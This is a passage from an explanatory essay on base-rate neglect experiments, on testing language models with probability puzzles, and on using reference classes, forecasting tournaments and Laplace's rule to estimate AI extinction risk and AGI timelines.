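A completed replication of Kahneman and Tversky's earlier paper on representativeness, from 1972, had 623 participants and reproduced the results for eight of the nine problems it tested. This supports the general claim that people judge probability by resemblance. But the 1972 paper dealt with questions such as whether people take account of sample size, so the replication did not test the Tom W problem or the engineers and lawyers problem.

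There is less formal evidence that base-rate neglect replicates, but the Constance questionnaire directly repeated the engineer–lawyer study. It found a gap of 10 points where Kahneman and Tversky had found 5. Both gaps are far smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

### The same numbers as urns and as cabs

Before Kahneman and Tversky, psychologists mostly studied this kind of reasoning with colored balls, and they usually found that people made the opposite error, giving new evidence too little weight. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) compared the two traditions in *How People Use Statistics* by giving different people the same numbers in two forms.

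In the urn version, urn A holds 80% green balls and urn B holds 20%. A computer picks urn A with a probability of 25% and urn B with 75%, and draws a green ball. How likely is it that the ball came from A? In the cab version, 25% of cabs are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was Green. Both have the same answer:

25/75 × 4 = 4/3, or 57%

With urns, many answers clustered at 25% (the base rate), 50% and 80%. The average of 52% combines these very different answers, so it doesn't show a general tendency to underrate the evidence slightly. With cabs, the cluster at 50% almost vanished and many more people answered about 80%. When the same people answered both versions, much of the shift came from those who gave the base rate for urns and the witness's accuracy for cabs.

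Neither side of the older dispute can explain all the errors. Very few people combined the two numbers, even though the urn problem specifies the random draw exactly and has no witness whose caution they had to guess at, so doubts about sampling and witnesses can't be the only cause. A general tendency to neglect base rates can't be the only cause either, because many people gave the base rate as their answer and ignored the ball.

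Bordalo and colleagues propose that people attend to whichever feature of a problem stands out and use only the number that goes with it. They asked participants how they had reached their answers, and those who overreacted to the evidence had paid more attention to it. They also changed what stood out by describing the evidence in terms of how well it matched each possibility. More people then answered 80%, and this accounted for almost all of the difference between answers to the urn and cab problems.

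Judging by how well the evidence matches sounds a lot like representativeness. The researchers went further by predicting when people would do it and then getting people to do it. But they still have to measure which features stand out, because they can't derive these from the theory and the wording of a problem.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Perhaps people would stop making the error if they could see its results. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave participants a neutrally worded problem with the original cab problem's numbers, so the correct answer after a positive signal was again 41%. Participants faced the problem 200 times. After each round they learned the actual outcome, and the screen kept a record of all past outcomes.

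More than half began by ignoring the base rate entirely. The average answer started at 64% and had fallen only to 54% by round 200, so after all that feedback people still thought the less likely possibility was the more likely one. Other groups did better:

| What participants had besides the feedback | Average answer in round 200 |
|---|---|
| The base rate and the accuracy | 54% |
| Neither number | 46% |
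| Both numbers, and a message after round one if their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Both numbers, and a running summary of the outcomes | 44% |
| Neither number, but a running summary | 41% |

People who had all the information needed to calculate the answer did worse than people who had to learn it from experience. The researchers blame misplaced confidence. In another variant, participants could lock in their answer at any point and stop looking at the feedback. Only half of those given the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without them. Telling people once that they were wrong was enough to make them look at the evidence already on their screens.

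This experiment is also a good reply to Gigerenzer's objections about single events and sampling. Participants saw the outcomes of repeated random draws, so a frequentist can calculate exactly how far off their answers were.

Learning from experience did not help people once the numbers changed. At the end, the researchers gave everyone a new problem with different numbers, and this time both groups knew them. The group that had started with the numbers did better, although some of its members still neglected the base rate. The other group had learned roughly how often one particular signal was right, and that rate no longer applied.

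### Do careful thinkers do better?

A popular explanation of base-rate neglect is that a fast, intuitive process matches the sketch to a stereotype, and a slow, deliberate process may then take the base rate into account. If so, people should use base rates more when they have time to think.

In an experiment at the University of Saskatchewan, 62 volunteers judged people from short sketches. One sketch described Paul, who has a beautiful home in a wealthy suburb and puts a lot of time into his career. Some volunteers also learned that Paul had been picked at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Everyone gave the first answer that came to mind, then a second after thinking for as long as they liked. The base rates affected even the first answers, and people who saw the base rates responded just as quickly as people who saw only the sketch. When the sketch and the base rate conflicted,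 about 30% of answers moved toward the base rate after more thought and 23% moved away from it.

People do seem to notice when the base rates and the sketch conflict. De Neys and Glumicic found in 2008 that people are more likely to reread the base rates, and to remember them later, when the sketch points the other way. But they tend to rely on one or the other instead of combining them. In the Saskatchewan experiment, most answers to the conflicting problems were above 90% or below 10%, and three quarters of the volunteers gave at least one answer in each range.

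Using only the base rate or only the stereotype ignores half the information, but relying on the stereotype is the worse mistake here. With 995 nurses and 5 doctors, the sketch would have to fit doctors 199 times as often as nurses to make the odds even. If it fits doctors 10 times as often, Paul is still about 95% likely to be a nurse. Someone who repeats the base rate is then off by less than 5 percentage points, while someone who follows the stereotype may be off by 85.

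Paul's sketch, like Tom W's, has no agreed likelihood ratio. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, therefore worked out a separate ratio for each of 80 students in Lisbon by asking what percentage of each group would fit a description. They then set the base rates so that Bayes' rule, applied to each student's figures, gave a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. The students also took a test of cognitive reflection, with questions whose tempting first answer is wrong.

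More reflective students made smaller errors, but their errors were more consistently in the same direction. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, so a student who is 20 points too high on one problem and 20 too low on the next has an average error of zero. A student who is 8 points too high on both has an average error of 8, despite being closer each time. So reflection helps with a single judgment, but the average of many careless judgments may sometimes be more accurate than the average of careful ones. The study tested 80 students from one university, so it needs repeating.

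### Language models

Researchers now give language models the same puzzles, but the famous versions are poor tests. Textbooks, papers and blog posts have printed the cab problem with its answer for decades, so a model that answers 41% may have calculated the answer or reproduced it from its training data. Changing the share of Green cabs from 15% to 25% makes the correct answer 57%, and a model that still answers 41% is probably repeating a memorized answer. A new cover story also helps, since a model might use the right method only because the problem mentions cabs, without being able to identify when the method applies.

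Early models could give a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. In a 2024 example, a model answered correctly, when asked in symbols, that one event is more probable than that event together with another. But when the question was about Linda, another of Kahneman and Tversky's characters, whose description makes her sound like a feminist, the model chose "bank teller and feminist" over "bank teller" until a hint in the prompt corrected it. In tests from October 2026, models came close to the exact Bayesian answers when using reasoning modes, in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers were still publishing results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in September 2026, but errors by those older models are weak evidence about current ones.

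## What can base rates tell us about AI risk, hype and timelines?

The taxicab problem includes a base rate, and a doctor can look one up. But someone who wants to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, or when it will match people at most kinds of work, first has to decide which past events to count. Forecasters call this group of events a reference class. They take the outside view when they start from the record of that group before considering the details of the current case.

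### Starting from a base rate and adjusting it

Suppose a city plans to open a tram line within three years, and the planners, looking at their own schedule, are 90% sure they will manage it. Of 20 similar lines in other cities, only 4 opened on time, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. This city has already bought all the land it needs. If the punctual projects had done so by this stage three times as often as the late ones, the odds become:

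1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or 43%

The good news about the land more than doubles the estimate, but it is still less than half of what the planners think.

Kahneman and Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when people use both equally well. Tetlock and Gardner later noted that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it, as Freitas-Groff (2023) recounts in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*.

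The best experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Each year, volunteers forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers gave randomly chosen volunteers up to an hour of training in probability, including how to use base rates. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The trained group's scores were 6% to 12% lower than the untrained group's in each of the four years.

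In the fourth year, trained forecasters also marked which of ten principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes and base rates was clearly linked to better forecasts, but the forecasters chose when to use them. And in the first year, a course on scenarios and assumptions had helped just as much as the one that taught base rates. So the training works, but base rates are probably only part of the reason.

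In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 trainee analysts in Canada a short lesson in drawing natural-frequency trees. The trainees judged the probabilities of two possibilities, exactly one of which had to be true. Their two answers added up to 91% on average before the lesson and 99% after it. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. All the test problems had base rates of 50%, so they couldn't show whether the analysts had stopped neglecting base rates.

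### False alarms, booms and displaced species

People have predicted the end of the world many times, always wrongly. Some skeptics about AI risk treat this record as a base rate and conclude that the next prediction will probably be wrong too. The usual reply is that nobody could have survived to record a true prediction of extinction. Survivors would find only false alarms whether the dangers had been large or small, so the false alarms are weak evidence about how large the dangers were.

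This reply doesn't apply to disasters that would leave survivors, such as a famine or an AI accident that killed thousands. Predictions of those can still go into a track record. The reply removes one argument that the risk of extinction is low, but it gives no reason to expect extinction. Anyone who thinks the risk is high still needs evidence about AI.

The argument about hype is similar. Most technologies that people expect to change everything don't, but a few, such as electricity, have transformed whole economies. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of major inventions that turn out to be transformative range from 1% to 18%, with a weighted average of about 14%. He stresses that "major" and "transformative" are his own judgment calls. The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a far higher figure,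 on average a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity.

The two definitions don't match exactly, so the comparison is only rough. To raise the probability from 14% to 70%, the evidence about AI in particular would have to be about 15 times as likely if AI is going to be transformative as if it isn't. Huge investments and excited headlines can't be evidence that strong, because the booms that disappointed had them too. Steady progress on work that people already pay for is much better evidence.

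Comparing AI to a new species is more worrying. Humans drove many other animals extinct, mostly without intending to, and an AI more capable than humans might do the same to us. One counterargument is that developers choose how to train a model, test it and decide whether to release it, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted.

That important difference moves AI from the class of new species to the class of manufactured products, but it doesn't settle how safe AI will be, because products have defects. Freitas-Groff's figures for the share of products with a serious defect range from practically zero to 58.5%, depending on the product and on what counts as serious.

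### How the reference class fixes the answer

Freitas-Groff collected several such classes to get a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. The table shows what some of the classes imply over fifty years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
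|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more capable one arose | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The row for inventions isn't zero, even though no invention has ever wiped out humanity, because Freitas-Groff started from an assumed prior that can never fall to zero. His estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes.

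Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which one a person has to rely on. The high estimates depend mostly on what humans did to other animals, so the more apt someone finds that comparison, the higher their starting estimate should be.

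### Are extinction probabilities worth stating?

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these classes is good enough. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and the answer might change by 20% with a different set of past data, but there are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no reliable theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroid impacts, so any estimate is guesswork.

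They also argue that we can't use a good track record to decide whom to trust, because ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggerated estimates of rare events. Imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second.

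*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on such risks. Words like "negligible" also express a probability, but readers interpret them differently. Numbers also let readers track how opinion changes as evidence comes in. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion.

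The Ukraine question was answered within months, though, whereas nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. A probability is a clear way to state an opinion about AI risk, but a 3% estimate deserves less trust than an insurer's 3%. The missing reference class doesn't make the risk small either, since someone who calls it negligible has no better base rate than someone who says 10%.

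### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Informed people disagree widely about the risk from AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, mostly without success. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

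In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

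| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The AI questions are the most relevant, but there are only four of them, and general improvements in language models would have raised several of the results at once. A person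 can also be wrong about how quickly AI improves but right that more capable AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and continuing the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast for the AI benchmarks.

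### The record of AI predictions

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

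That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's data had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, which included the entry "expert authority". The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

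Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups differ, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic. The joke still has some truth, since all the groups except the last predicted dates 10 to 25 years away more often than other dates. But published predictions may overstate how optimistic researchers were, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish. The database counted one survey from the 1970s as a single prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the few well-known public predictions from before 1980. Most of the computer scientists surveyed thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

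Modern surveys avoid some of this selection by asking a whole panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey, run in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all useful work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

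The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so someone who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The wording of the question matters even more. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

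### Laplace's rule

One can also leave out opinions and use only the fact that researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded. The 18th-century mathematician Laplace worked out what to expect after an unbroken run of results when one knows nothing else. After n years without success, his rule gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) that the next year will fail too. For the next m years, one multiplies:

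(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is what remains:

**m/(n+m+1)**

After 70 years, the chance of AGI in the next 10 is 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson made the same calculation in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* in 2021. With 64 years of failure and 16 years left until the end of 2036, he got a 20% chance of AGI by then. He thought this was much too high because, before any years of failure are counted, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Simply counting months instead of years raises the chance for the first ten years to 99%.

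Davidson therefore chose a more realistic chance for the first year, based on how long other ambitious technologies took. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes m/(n+m+N−1), and Laplace's version is the case where N is 2. With Davidson's central choice of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%, and today's estimate for the next ten years falls from 12% to 10/379, or less than 3%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how hard one thinks AGI looked in 1956, and much less on the 70 years of failure since.

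Davidson also counted trials in units other than years. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains, one version counts a trial each time the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system grows by 1%. A doubling is then about 70 trials, so a year in which computing power doubles contains far more trials than a year in which it barely grows. Because he expected rapid growth, his central estimate for 2036 rose to 15%. Part of the rise came from giving half the weight to a later starting date, when the computing power needed to match a human brain first became affordable. Counting researchers' working years instead gave 8%. After weighing the different versions, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

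One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that the method is useless. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of independent trials, but argues that a different model with similar inputs would give similar results. A more serious limitation, which he also acknowledges, is that the method leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to the goal.

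In November 2025, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for 166 years, so Laplace's rule gave a chance of 1/168, or 0.6%, that someone would prove it within a year. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. One surprise among many open problems doesn't refute the rule, but anyone who had followed AI's progress in mathematics had good reason to estimate a higher chance.

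### Scoring the skeptics too

A base rate for AI predictions should include predictions that AI will not do something soon, as well as predictions by AI enthusiasts. People often quote the enthusiasts' many failed predictions. Armstrong and Sotala mention Turing's 1950 estimate that computers would pass his test 30% of the time by 2000, and a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade.

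Recent cautious forecasts have done badly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, followed about a year later. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed the testing group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

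A single surprise doesn't make someone a bad forecaster. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and someone who gives that chance to forty different events should expect about one of them to happen. But many of the surprises about AI have been in the same direction, which suggests that these forecasters started too low or adjusted too slowly.

Low scores on new tests have also misled people. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve every task and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Anyone who took the March result as a sign of a lasting limit was wrong within eight months. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass, so low first scores are normal. The time models took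 to go from low to high scores on earlier tests is a better base rate for how long the limit will last.
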